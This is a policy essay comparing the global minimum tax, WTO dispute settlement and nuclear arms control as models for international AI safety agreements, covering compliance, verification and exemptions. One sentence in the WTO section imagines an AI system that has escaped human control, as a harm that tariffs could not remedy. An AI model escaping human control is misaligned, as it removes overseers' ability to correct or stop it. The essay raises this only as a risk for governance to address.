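| The haven | The haven | €13 million | €13 million |
| The parent's home state, but not the haven | The home state | €5 million | €13 million |
| Neither, but other states where the group operates | Those other states | €5 million | €13 million |
| Nobody | Nobody | €5 million | €5 million |

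The company pays €13 million as long as any government applies the rules, so it saves nothing if the haven refuses to take part. The haven gains nothing either, because another government collects €8 million that the haven could have collected.

In the earlier example of a treaty with twenty states, a state benefited from joining only once more than six others had joined. With the global minimum tax, the parent company's home government can change a tax haven's incentives on its own. That government has a reason to hesitate, since companies might move their headquarters to a country without the income inclusion rule. The undertaxed profits rule removes much of the benefit of moving, because other countries can tax the group wherever its headquarters are.

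Tax havens have behaved roughly as this reasoning predicts. The Fair Tax Foundation's *The global minimum tax is bruised but very much alive and kicking* lists Barbados, Guernsey, the Isle of Man and the United Arab Emirates among those moving to a 15 per cent domestic top-up tax. The foundation, a British non-profit, campaigned for the minimum tax.

The rules do not end tax competition altogether. A haven could collect the €8 million and hand some of it back as a grant. Bunn and Bray, who criticise the tax, point out that it favours grants and refundable credits over ordinary tax credits, so governments that want to compete have a reason to switch to subsidies.

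### From agreement to exemption

In 1998 the OECD proposed sanctions on tax havens that refused to share information about tax evaders, but the United States led the resistance and the project lapsed. A corporate minimum tax became a realistic prospect only in 2021, when the Biden administration endorsed a rate of 21 per cent. That June the G7, a group of large rich democracies, settled on at least 15 per cent. Janet Yellen, then US Treasury Secretary, said the tax would end the "race-to-the-bottom", according to Fortune's *Tech giants could face big tax hit* (2021). The World Economic Forum's *Countries agree with plan to set minimum corporate tax rate* (2021) reports that by October countries with 90 per cent of the world economy had agreed to the plan, and only 4 of the 140 in the talks had stayed out.

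The 2021 agreement had two parts, and only the minimum tax made much progress. The other part, Pillar One, would have let countries tax some of the profits that the largest companies earn from customers within their borders. It needed a multilateral treaty, and governments missed their June 2024 deadline for one. States could enact the minimum tax one at a time, which may be why it moved faster. But Pillar One would also have required governments to give up revenue to one another, so the difference in speed does not show that national legislation is always quicker.

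European Union members unanimously adopted the minimum tax through a directive. Most had to apply the income inclusion rule from the end of 2023 and the undertaxed profits rule a year later, though members with few large multinational groups could delay both for six years. By August 2025, 65 countries had drafted or passed legislation to implement the tax.

The US Congress never did. It objected above all to the undertaxed profits rule, which would let a foreign government tax profits that an American company had made in the United States. The United States already had a minimum tax on its companies' foreign profits, but at a lower rate and averaged across countries.

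President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement on his first day back in office in January 2025. Mondaq's *The Side-by-side Package And The Global Minimum Tax* describes what followed. In May, Congress proposed a retaliatory tax, section 899, on certain payments to people and companies connected with countries that had "unfair foreign taxes", including the undertaxed profits rule. In June the G7 agreed in principle to exempt American groups from that rule and from the income inclusion rule, and Congress dropped section 899. Many other governments in the talks worried that the exemption would put them at a disadvantage, but on 5 January 2026 the OECD announced that the 147 participating countries and jurisdictions had agreed to a "side-by-side" package that included it.

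Under the package, groups with an American parent can opt out of both backstop rules, but they still owe domestic top-up taxes in the countries where they operate. Other countries can apply for the same treatment. Mondaq's *The New Pillar Two Framework* lists conditions that include a headline corporate tax rate of at least 20 per cent, a domestic minimum tax of at least 15 per cent and no material risk that companies will pay less than 15 per cent on domestic profits. As of January, only the United States had qualified. Bloomberg Tax's *Nations Beside US Can Seek Own Version of Global Minimum Tax* (2026) reports that in May John Peterson, an OECD official, called the result "a more accommodative regime" in which different forms of the tax can coexist.

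Governments have since begun to put the package into law. Ireland's November bill backdates the American exemption to the start of the year and keeps the Irish top-up tax on American groups (Legal 500, *Irish Finance Bill*, 2026). Britain has published draft legislation. In September the OECD also issued a framework for peer review of national laws and acted against one form of evasion. Slaughter and May's *Tax And The City* (2026) describes how a state could tax only companies that would otherwise owe a top-up elsewhere, and so take the revenue without raising any company's total bill. Such a tax will no longer count towards the 15 per cent.

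### Rescue or hollowing-out

Some people see the package as a rescue because Section 899 had threatened the entire project, and the exemption removed that threat while leaving the domestic top-up taxes in place. The OECD had estimated that the minimum tax would raise $155 billion to $192 billion a year. The Fair Tax Foundation thinks the package may reduce that by 25 to 30 per cent, to roughly $110 billion to $145 billion. It cites official Dutch and British assessments, which put the loss at 26 and 30 per cent. Those two countries may not be representative, and the OECD expects no significant global loss, although the foundation says the OECD has not published detailed modelling to support this.

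American companies still pay the minimum tax. Apple's main Irish unit set aside $1.4 billion for it in the year to September 2025, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). Ireland expects to collect about €2 billion in top-up taxes in 2026, €5 billion in 2027, when a few companies will pay for two periods at once, and about €3 billion a year after that.

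The argument that the package hollows out the tax depends on what would happen if a haven repealed its domestic top-up tax. If the parent company in the worked example is American, the second and third rows of the table no longer apply, so no other government could then collect the €8 million under the global rules.

The United States' tax on foreign profits is only a partial substitute for the global rules. Suppose an American group earns €100 million in a haven that taxes it at 5 per cent and €100 million in a country that taxes it at 25 per cent. Its average foreign rate is 15 per cent, and the Fair Tax Foundation says that 14 per cent is enough to cancel the American tax. The group would therefore owe nothing more, whereas the global rules would charge it extra tax on its haven profits regardless of what it paid elsewhere. Mondaq's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System And New Safe Harbors*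 also raises the possibility that companies based in other countries will move their headquarters to the United States to benefit from the exemption.

So far the havens seem pleased with the revenue. *Φορολογικοί παράδεισοι* (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, 2026), a Greek summary of Financial Times reporting, says Guernsey doubled its forecast for 2025 to £88 million, compared with £48 million from all corporate taxes the year before. Bermuda raised its first-year estimate from $188 million to $291 million. Guernsey's treasury lead said fewer than 10 per cent of multinationals were leaving because of the tax. These figures are encouraging, but they relate mostly to 2025, before the exemption took effect, and they measure what havens collect. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) quotes the tax commentator Andrew Leahey, who proposes the better test of whether multinationals pay more tax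 overall and have less incentive to shift profits.

For now the rescue reading seems more accurate, because the domestic top-up taxes remain in force and governments are collecting them. It is less clear that the taxes would last if one or two havens decided to compete for American companies again. Governments plan to review the arrangement in 2029, shortly after the next US presidential election.

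### A safety standard in national law

An AI version of the regime would replace the 15 per cent rate with a minimum safety standard, such as tests and security measures required before a developer trains or releases a frontier model. The country where the data centre stands would apply the standard first. If it did not, the developer's home country could regulate the company's training abroad, much as it can tax the company's foreign profits under the income inclusion rule. If neither acted, other countries could bar the model from their markets.

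This design works best against a developer that moves its training runs to a country with weak rules. The home country would hold the company to the same standard wherever it trained, so the company would gain little by moving, and the host country would have less reason to offer weak rules.

The worked-out proposal closest to the minimum tax is jurisdictional certification, from Trager and colleagues. A new International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies, checking that each had enacted the agreed standards and could enforce them. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* likewise mentions that future rules might limit access to powerful AI in countries that govern it poorly.

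Trager and colleagues suggest three kinds of licence as one version of the standards. Developers would need the first to train a model with more than a set amount of compute, such as 10^24 operations, and the limit would change as algorithms improved. Companies that trained such models would need the second, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need the third. National regulators would deal with the companies directly, which reduces the risk that trade secrets will leak through an international inspectorate. Small states could ask the new organisation to monitor companies for them.

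The proposal also addresses the problem of who will punish violators. To be certified, a state would have to write the trade restrictions into its own law. The restrictions would then apply to violators by default, and a government would have to use political capital to waive them rather than to impose them. Trager and colleagues admit that this would make the agreement harder to launch, and that if a few key markets left, others could follow in a cascade.

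Their models are the regimes for civil aviation, shipping and money laundering, not the tax. In aviation, the United States can bar a country's airlines if its government does not meet international safety standards. The minimum tax seldom appears in debates about AI. Werfel (2025), in *Don't Let the US Sit Out AI's Version of the Olympics*, comes closest to invoking it. Werfel, who ran the US tax authority from 2023 to early 2025, argues that the United States lost influence over the tax rules by failing to engage in the talks and could make the same mistake with AI. He presents the talks as a warning and does not propose the backstop rules as a model. The January package also weakens his warning, because the United States obtained an exemption that 147 governments accepted, even though it had walked out.

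### Revenue, accounts and late corrections

The tax backstop raises revenue for the government that uses it, but a government that shuts out a foreign AI model collects nothing, and its own people and companies lose a product. If the model would have added €1 billion a year to the economy, enforcement costs roughly that much each year, and more for more capable models. Governments would therefore be most tempted to make exceptions for the most capable models, which are the ones the standard exists to control. A country with its own AI developers might be glad to exclude a foreign rival, but few countries have developers at the frontier.

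A closer copy of the top-up tax would let the importing country admit the model, test it and charge the developer a levy for having avoided regulation at home. This would restore the financial incentive, but it would not address dangers that arise during training or from the developer's own use of the model before release.

Tax authorities also have much better information than AI regulators do. The minimum tax relies mainly on financial accounts that companies already prepare, and two governments can separately calculate a shortfall in tax and compare their figures. AI developers don't report a model's safety in any agreed unit. Regulators can use training compute to decide which models to scrutinize, but it doesn't tell them whether those models are safe.

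The lack of a common measure would matter most when a powerful state asked for special treatment. In the tax talks, governments could at least list the rates a national system had to meet to qualify for the side-by-side exemption. They would find it harder to dispute a state's claim that its AI rules were as good as the international standard.

AI regulators also cannot count on correcting a mistake later. A government can collect underpaid tax a year or two late and lose little, but closing a market does not retrieve a stolen model or undo an attack planned with it. Trager and colleagues recognise that a model is much harder to contain once it has been trained, and want regulation to begin before training. They also concede that governments would find software harder to control than physical goods. Denying market access is a more suitable penalty for harms such as fraud or discrimination,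 where a regulator can suspend a product and readmit it once the developer has fixed the fault.

Military systems would escape much of this. Trager and colleagues confine their proposal to civilian AI because they expect military arms control to be slower and more difficult. The EU's AI Act excludes systems intended solely for military, defence or national-security purposes, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that similar exceptions recur in the countries it examines. A government could therefore avoid the standard by taking a frontier project under military control.

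The US exemption is the most discouraging part of the precedent for AI. The backstop rules were meant to pressure any state that stayed out, and they appear to have worked on small havens. The United States responded with a threat of its own and won the exemption. Chatham House argues that because the United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and could regulate them at home, it has no incentive to constrain them through an international agreement.

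A similar exemption would do more damage in AI than it has in tax. American multinationals book large profits abroad, so foreign governments can still charge them domestic top-up taxes. An American developer that trains its models in the United States has no foreign host government to apply the standard. If other countries also agreed not to use market access against it, they would have no say over how it built its models.

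## The case for WTO dispute settlement as the model

No tribunal could hear the American objections to the minimum tax, so governments settled the matter through threats and concessions. A WTO member that thinks another has broken the rules can bring a complaint, and a panel of outsiders decides who is right. Supporters of the WTO as a model for AI argue that rivals with large conflicting interests accepted compulsory rulings because each gained from a system that limited retaliation.

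WTO dispute settlement rests on a bargain made in 1994. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which the WTO took over, a government that lost a case could block the ruling. This frustrated the United States, and it increasingly relied on Section 301 of its Trade Act of 1974, which lets it impose duties on countries whose trade practices it considers unfair. Other governments wanted to stop Washington from ruling on its own trade complaints. They gave up the power to block rulings, and in return the United States agreed that members would retaliate only with WTO permission and in proportion to the harm.

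In the repeated game described earlier, a single violation permanently ended restraint. The same threat would be ruinous in trade, where violations are common and governments often disagree in good faith about what a rule means. Proportionate penalties let governments punish a violation and keep trading. With a similar arrangement for AI, a dispute between the United States and China over one data centre would not have to end the whole agreement.

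### From complaint to retaliation

A case begins with consultations between the two governments. If they have not settled after 60 days, the complainant can request a panel, usually of three trade specialists. The respondent can block the first request, as the United States did in November 2026 when Brazil challenged two Section 301 duties of 25 and 12.5 per cent, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). At the second request, the Dispute Settlement Body, on which all members sit, sets up the panel unless every member objects, including the complainant. TPM Consultants' *October 2026* (2026) reports that Russia obtained a panel on the EU's carbon border charge this way in September 2026.

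A panel's report becomes binding when the Dispute Settlement Body adopts it. Here too, only a unanimous objection can prevent adoption, unless one of the parties appeals. Appeals used to go to the Appellate Body, a standing court whose seven members heard cases in groups of three. It could uphold, modify or reverse a panel's legal findings.

The loser then has a reasonable period, normally no more than 15 months, to change the offending law or practice. If the parties disagree about whether it has done so, another panel can decide. A winner that is still dissatisfied can ask for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. If the loser disputes the proposed amount, arbitrators set a limit that matches the continuing harm.

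This arbitration, under Article 22.6 of the dispute rules, is compulsory and determines only how much retaliation the winner may impose. Some members now also use voluntary arbitration, under Article 25, to replace appeals, and those arbitrators decide whether the panel got the law right. A dispute between Indonesia and the EU over palm oil involves both kinds. Indonesia had asked to retaliate, and arbitration over the amount had begun. In June 2026 the parties agreed to suspend it so that any argument about compliance could come first, with the option of an appeal to Article 25 arbitrators, according to the EEAS's *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026*. (The EEAS is the EU's diplomatic service.)

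### Brazil's cotton complaint

Brazil complained in 2002 that American subsidies were encouraging overproduction of cotton and depressing the world price. It won before the panel in 2004 and on appeal in 2005. The United States repealed one subsidy but kept others. In 2008, after another panel and appeal, Brazil established that the United States had still not complied.

In August 2009 arbitrators limited retaliation to a fixed $147.3 million a year for subsidies that depressed the price, plus an amount for export credit guarantees that would vary with how much the United States used them. Brazil applied the formula for 2010 as follows.

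| | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Subsidies that depressed the price | 147.3 |
| Export credit guarantees | 682.0 |
| Total authorised retaliation | 829.3 |

Brazil planned to use about $591 million of this for tariffs on American goods and the other $238 million to suspend protection for American intellectual property and services. In March 2010 it published a list of 102 goods that would face the tariffs. The United States negotiated before the tariffs took effect and agreed to pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers. It stopped paying in 2013 and settled the case in 2014 with a final payment of $300 million.

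Brazil, a middle-sized economy, forced the United States to bargain, which is impressive, and the prospect of losing patent and copyright protection presumably gave influential American companies a reason to want a deal. But the case took 12 years, and for part of that time American taxpayers were paying Brazilian farmers so that the US government could keep subsidising American ones. When the arbitrators assessed the subsidies that depressed prices, they also counted only the harm to Brazil, though the low prices had hurt growers elsewhere too.

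Larger penalties have not worked faster. The United States and the EU filed complaints about each other's aid to Boeing and Airbus in 2004. Arbitrators authorised American retaliation of $7.5 billion a year in 2019 and European retaliation of about $4 billion a year in 2020. Both sides imposed tariffs, then agreed in 2021 to suspend them for five years.

### How often members comply

Members had filed about 590 complaints by the end of 2019. The largest economies have filed the most. The Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) reports 124 complaints by the United States and 114 by the EU.

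Bruce Wilson, then head of the WTO's legal division, reviewed the record in 2007 and found that losing members had complied in most cases. Compliance here means that governments changed the offending rules, which doesn't necessarily restore the lost trade. Studies of the effect on trade disagree. Bechtel and Sattler (2015), in *What Is Litigation in the World Trade Organization Worth?*, estimated that a complainant's exports to the respondent in the affected sector rose by about $10.5 billion over the three years after a panel ruling. Chaudoin, Kucik and Pelc (2016), in *Do WTO Disputes Actually Increase Trade?*, found little evidence that disputes on average increase the respondent's imports of the products at issue. The evidence that governments usually respond to rulings is therefore stronger than the evidence that rulings reliably undo the damage.

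Some governments have held out against WTO rulings for decades. The United States lost a case in 2000 over a law that lets many bars and shops play broadcast music without paying royalties. In June 2026 it submitted status report number 246 on its compliance. The EU was on number 209 in a dispute over its approvals of genetically modified crops, though it maintains that the ruling doesn't cover its approval system. Neither government has left the WTO over these cases, and neither has its opponent, which is some evidence that the system can keep disputes it cannot resolve from escalating.

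### How one member disabled the court

The 1994 WTO agreement removed the losing party's veto over rulings but left every WTO member a veto over appointments to the Appellate Body. The United States used that veto to block one reappointment in 2016 and every appointment from 2017. The Appellate Body shrank as terms expired, and from 10 December 2019 it had only one of the three members needed to hear an appeal (Sidley, *International Trade Update*, 2020).

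The United States complains that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations to which WTO members had never agreed. In October 2026 it listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. One long-running grievance is over "zeroing", a way of calculating duties on underpriced imports that ignores sales at higher prices, which makes the duties larger. The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against zeroing, although the United States insisted that it had never given up the practice in the negotiations. The United States also objected that the Appellate Body missed its 90-day deadline and let its own members finish cases after their terms had ended.

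Some of these objections have merit, and three American administrations, from both parties, have maintained them. But 132 members want the vacancies filled. In November 2026 they proposed this for the 102nd time, and the United States again refused.

A losing government can still appeal, but nobody can hear the appeal, and the panel's report stays unadopted in the meantime. Trade lawyers call this an appeal "into the void". The Mail & Guardian reports 25 such appeals, four of them in the past year. According to Third World Network, the United States made one in early 2026 against a ruling for China in a dispute that touched on renewable energy. The EU campaigns against the practice but has also used it. EEAS's *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026* defends the EU's November 2025 appeal in a case about subsidies paid through a third country, and offers more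 detail once a court can hear the appeal.

The veto has not stopped governments from using the system. Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the WTO's director-general, calls it a myth that dispute settlement no longer functions, and The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) reports 55 new cases despite the paralysis. That is about eight a year since the end of 2019, compared with an average of about 24 a year before. Many losing governments choose not to appeal so that the case can proceed. Others use the ruling as a basis for talks. China and Türkiye have repeatedly asked the WTO to delay adopting a July 2026 panel report on Turkish restrictions on Chinese electric vehicles while they look for a settlement.

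An AI treaty could avoid this failure fairly easily by letting a majority appoint the judges or keeping each judge in office until a successor arrives. Such a rule would have kept the Appellate Body open, but it would not have made the United States obey a court it considered illegitimate, and removing the veto might have kept the country from joining.

### The interim appeal arrangement

In 2020 a group of WTO members created a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Participants agree in advance to take appeals among themselves to Article 25 arbitration and to accept the result. Three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten hear each appeal. The WTO's ordinary rules on compliance and retaliation then apply to the award (Pauwelyn 2023, *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)*).

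Cambodia joined the WTO arbitration scheme in September 2026, bringing it to 62 WTO members with 60.4 per cent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*. The total counts the EU and each of its 27 states separately. China, Japan, Brazil and Britain take part, but the United States does not. In late October 2026, Okonjo-Iweala was still urging Indonesia to join.

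Participants have seldom needed the arrangement, which had produced only two awards by July 2025. Both seem to have had an effect. After the first, Colombia eventually revoked its duties on frozen fries from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands.

The second award is more relevant to AI because it concerned technology and went against China. Chinese courts had been issuing orders that stopped owners of patents on technical standards, such as those for mobile phones, from suing in other countries. The EU complained and won on appeal. EU Reporter's *Following WTO ruling favourable to EU, China announces withdrawal* (2026) reports that China told the WTO it had dropped the policy, citing a September 2025 notice from its Supreme People's Court. China IPR's *China's ASI strategic retreat and WTO compliance* (2026) is more cautious. It reports searching for the notice without finding it, but also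 knowing of no new orders of this kind since the ruling.

China has accepted compulsory appeals and has apparently changed a technology policy after losing one. This is the best evidence in the WTO's recent record that a major rival will submit to a tribunal. But the dispute was about patent royalties, and the orders mattered less to Beijing strategically than a frontier model would.

Members have made little progress towards restoring the full system. In 2022 they set a 2024 deadline, which they missed. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) finds signs of agreement only on helping developing countries use the procedure, and no reported progress on that since December 2024. Ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026 but left without a declaration or agreement on their core priorities, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026).

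Members returned to the subject that autumn with information sessions, including one on making panel reports final, which would abolish appeals and so stop members from blocking reports by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case. Wider reform talks are under way on decision-making, development and other matters, but Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) rated the prospects of agreement as poor in October, and the next ministerial conference is not due until 2028. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to stay out of action for years and conclude that many of the reform proposals would weaken appeals, so bringing the United States back might mean accepting a court with less power over it.

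### National security and the chip complaint

Article XXI of the GATT lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances, including "war or other emergency in international relations". For decades governments avoided testing the limits of this exception. If each member may decide for itself when the exception applies, any member can escape any rule by citing security, but if a panel decides, trade experts judge matters of national defence.

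A WTO panel first ruled in 2019 on whether panels can review security measures. Ukraine had complained that Russia was restricting the passage of Ukrainian goods across its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia replied that the panel had no authority to review a security measure, and the United States, which was not a party to the case, also took that position. The panel disagreed. It held that whether an emergency exists is a matter of fact, which a panel can examine, and described an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability around a state. A member may largely define its own security interests, but it must do so in good faith, and its measures must have a plausible connection to them. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine plainly met the test.

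The United States lost on the same clause in December 2022. It had imposed tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium in 2018, arguing that dependence on imports threatened its security. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye complained, and panels found that the global surplus of metal did not amount to an emergency in international relations. The United States rejected the rulings and said it would not remove the tariffs because of them. The following month it appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members and so could not hear the case.

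Three days after those rulings, on 12 December 2022, China filed a complaint about American export controls on advanced chips and the equipment to make them. China claimed that the controls broke rules against export restrictions and against discrimination between trading partners, among others, and accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security (Kanth 2022, *Trade*). The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) agreed to talk but maintained that WTO dispute settlement could not review security matters.

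Nothing visible came of it. In January 2026 USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* still listed the dispute as pending, with no panel. China could have obtained a panel with a second request, but it may have seen little point, since the United States could have blocked any defeat by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body. China also wasn't certain to win. The 2019 panel's definition of an emergency includes "heightened tension", which might describe relations between Washington and Beijing, although the steel panels set a demanding standard for how serious the tension must be.

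The complaint against the controls is the closest the WTO has come to a dispute over frontier AI between the two leading states, and it was never adjudicated. The United States denied that the WTO could review such measures even while the Appellate Body still worked, so supporters of the model can only partly blame that body's absence. Nearly every serious dispute under an AI agreement would raise the same objection. A treaty could overcome that objection only by omitting the security exception or by giving outsiders the final say on when it applied. Governments that refused both for steel would have more reason to refuse them for AI.

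### Which AI disputes would fit

WTO procedure suits disputes in which the facts are mostly public, the damage is economic and the loser can fix the problem by changing a rule. Market access for AI products would produce many such disputes. For example, the EU might bar an American model for failing a safety test, and the United States might claim that the test was designed to protect European companies. A panel could compare how the EU treats foreign and domestic models and ask whether a less restrictive test would ensure the same level of safety. If the EU lost, it could revise the test and admit the model.

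A tribunal could also help with jurisdictional certification, the proposal by Trager and colleagues under which certified countries would restrict AI trade with uncertified ones. A government that lost its certificate could argue before the tribunal that the decision was wrong or politically motivated. The proposal may also need such a body because trade restrictions with a regulatory purpose draw complaints at the WTO itself, as the EU's carbon charge has.

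Even these disputes would test the existing rules. WTO law has separate agreements for goods, services and intellectual property, and a model that customers use over the internet does not clearly fall under any one of them. Members still disagree about how far the rules apply to digital trade. Since 1998 they had agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as software downloads, but that agreement lapsed in March 2026 because they found no consensus to renew it. By May, 60 of the 166 members had joined a separate agreement to ban the duties permanently.

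WTO dispute settlement is much less suited to dealing with secret AI development. A government bringing a WTO complaint has to identify the measure it objects to, and most measures are easy to find because they are tariffs, published laws or lines in a budget. The WTO has no inspectors to look for hidden ones. A government that suspected its rival of conducting a prohibited training run would have to find it alone and then prove its case with evidence that its intelligence services might not want to reveal.

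Slow cases would also weaken the incentive to comply. WTO arbitrators generally do not penalise a member for the years before retaliation begins. Suppose that a state gains 10 units a year from a violation, and that retaliation would start after eight years, roughly as long as Brazil waited. The state can stop on the last day and keep all 80 units. In the cotton case, one group of farmers gained at the expense of others. In AI, eight years of violation might produce a lead that no later penalty could remove. Judges who could order an immediate halt would reduce the problem, but WTO panels lack that power, and the American objections to the Appellate Body suggest that it would be hard to create.

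Proportionality, the feature that made the 1994 bargain acceptable, works badly when the harm is widespread. Suppose that a dangerous training run gains a state 10 units and imposes an expected loss of 1 unit on each of 100 other countries, or 100 units in total. If each complainant may retaliate only for its own loss, as Brazil could over the price-depressing subsidies, and each unit of retaliation reduces the violator's gain by 1, the run stays profitable until ten countries have won cases. Small countries would struggle to inflict even 1 unit of retaliation. Antigua and Barbuda won a case against American restrictions on online gambling, and in 2007 arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by $21 million a year, a negligible sum for the United States, which never removed the restrictions to Antigua's satisfaction.

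Matching harm with harm would not work after an irreversible accident. There would be no continuing measure to withdraw, and tariffs could not compensate other countries for a pandemic started with the help of AI or for a system that had escaped human control. A tribunal might still assign blame and set damages, but the WTO offers little guidance on either.

Greenspon observes that most large economies belong to the WTO, so members have few good alternatives, whereas a country that stayed out of an AI agreement would generally be no worse off than those that signed. A government accepts an adverse WTO ruling on cotton or patents partly because it wants to keep the rest of its trade. An AI tribunal would need similar leverage over its members, perhaps through access to chips or markets, before the leading states had much reason to obey it.

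## The case for nuclear arms control as the model

People who expect little trust between Washington and Beijing tend to look to nuclear arms control because its inspectors have to find out what governments are doing in places those governments would rather keep closed. WTO panels, by contrast, rule on tariffs and laws that anyone can look up. Supporters of the nuclear model hold that the United States and the Soviet Union limited the most dangerous technology they had because both feared a nuclear war and each could check what the other was doing. Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, also credit fear with building public support for the treaties.

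"Nuclear arms control" covers three different arrangements. The failed Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put nuclear technology under international control. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is a bargain between states that have nuclear weapons and states that do not. The treaties between Washington and Moscow limited the two rivals' arsenals. AI proposals that cite nuclear arms control as a precedent usually borrow from one of these, and the success of one is weak evidence that another would succeed.

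### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented his government's plan for controlling atomic energy to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage, including uranium mining, and would license and inspect all other atomic activities. States that cheated would be punished, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the system was working. *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now*, from CISAC, a Stanford University research centre, calls the offer "unprecedented and noble".

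The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with a ban on the bomb first and controls later. It had reason to reject Baruch's order, which would have let foreigners survey Soviet mines and factories while the Americans kept their bombs. The Americans had reason to reject the Soviet order because they would have had to disarm on the strength of a promise. The talks had effectively failed by the end of 1946, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

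A state that led in AI would face the same difficulty if it proposed joint control. Its rival would have to open its data centres, and perhaps stop its best projects, while the leader kept the models and expertise it already had. Even if both stopped development on the same day, the agreement would preserve the gap between them.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had tested a weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

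Many countries accepted a permanently inferior status. Most of them had no prospect of building a bomb, and those that could have built one often worried more about their neighbours than about the superpowers. For them, giving up the option was worthwhile if their neighbours gave it up too. This is an assurance game, and inspections give each country confidence that the others are complying. Access to civilian nuclear technology was a further incentive.

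The NPT's disarmament promise has no timetable, and the treaty did not stop the Soviet arsenal from growing roughly fourfold between 1968 and the mid-1980s. A similar AI agreement might keep frontier systems out of most countries while the two leading countries continued to race each other.

### How safeguards work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that members without nuclear weapons keep their promise not to build them. Its basic method is to audit their nuclear material. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg. It should then hold 110 kg. If inspectors measure only 109 kg, they have to decide whether the missing kilogram, called "material unaccounted for", is a measurement error or has been taken.

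The International Atomic Energy Agency plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It also sets a target for how soon inspectors should detect that such an amount is missing, based on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon.

| Unused material | Significant quantity | Target for detection |
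|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

Some critics think these amounts are too high, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium. Accounting also becomes less informative as plants get bigger. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1 per cent, up to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, could disappear within the margin of error.

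Inspectors therefore watch the material as well as count it. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, review this system in their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared facilities with over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals that show whether anybody has opened a container or moved equipment.

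All of this concerned material that governments had declared. Iraq had been a member of the NPT since 1969 and regularly admitted inspectors. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in buildings at a site they had been visiting for years. The programme had not shown up in the accounts, which covered only declared material.

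The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which its board approved as a model in 1997. States that adopt it must declare much more, including uranium mines, the manufacture of centrifuges and related research. Inspectors can interview operators, visit other places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take swabs that can reveal microscopic traces of enriched uranium or plutonium. Adoption is voluntary, and by MIRI's count 144 states allowed such inspections in June 2025.

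Iraq's case is a warning for any AI agreement that starts with states registering their data centres. A register makes the registered chips harder to misuse, but it does not reveal unregistered ones. Whether inspectors could find those is a separate technical question.

### Limits between rivals

In the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement (SALT I) of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their launchers for long-range ballistic missiles. Each side counted the other's silos and submarines without sending inspectors, using satellites and other intelligence, which treaties call "national technical means". Each also promised not to interfere with the other's counting.

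The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground tests because they were hard to detect. Negotiators later froze the number of launchers, partly because satellites could detect them. But satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried. Both sides fitted several to each missile, and the number of warheads kept rising under the freeze. Under a cap on compute, AI capabilities could similarly keep rising if developers shifted effort from larger training runs to more efficient algorithms.

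The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went much further, banning all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, of which 1,846 were Soviet. Each country could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. Inspectors also lived beside one missile factory in each country. They could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to hold a banned missile, though they could not enter the factory.

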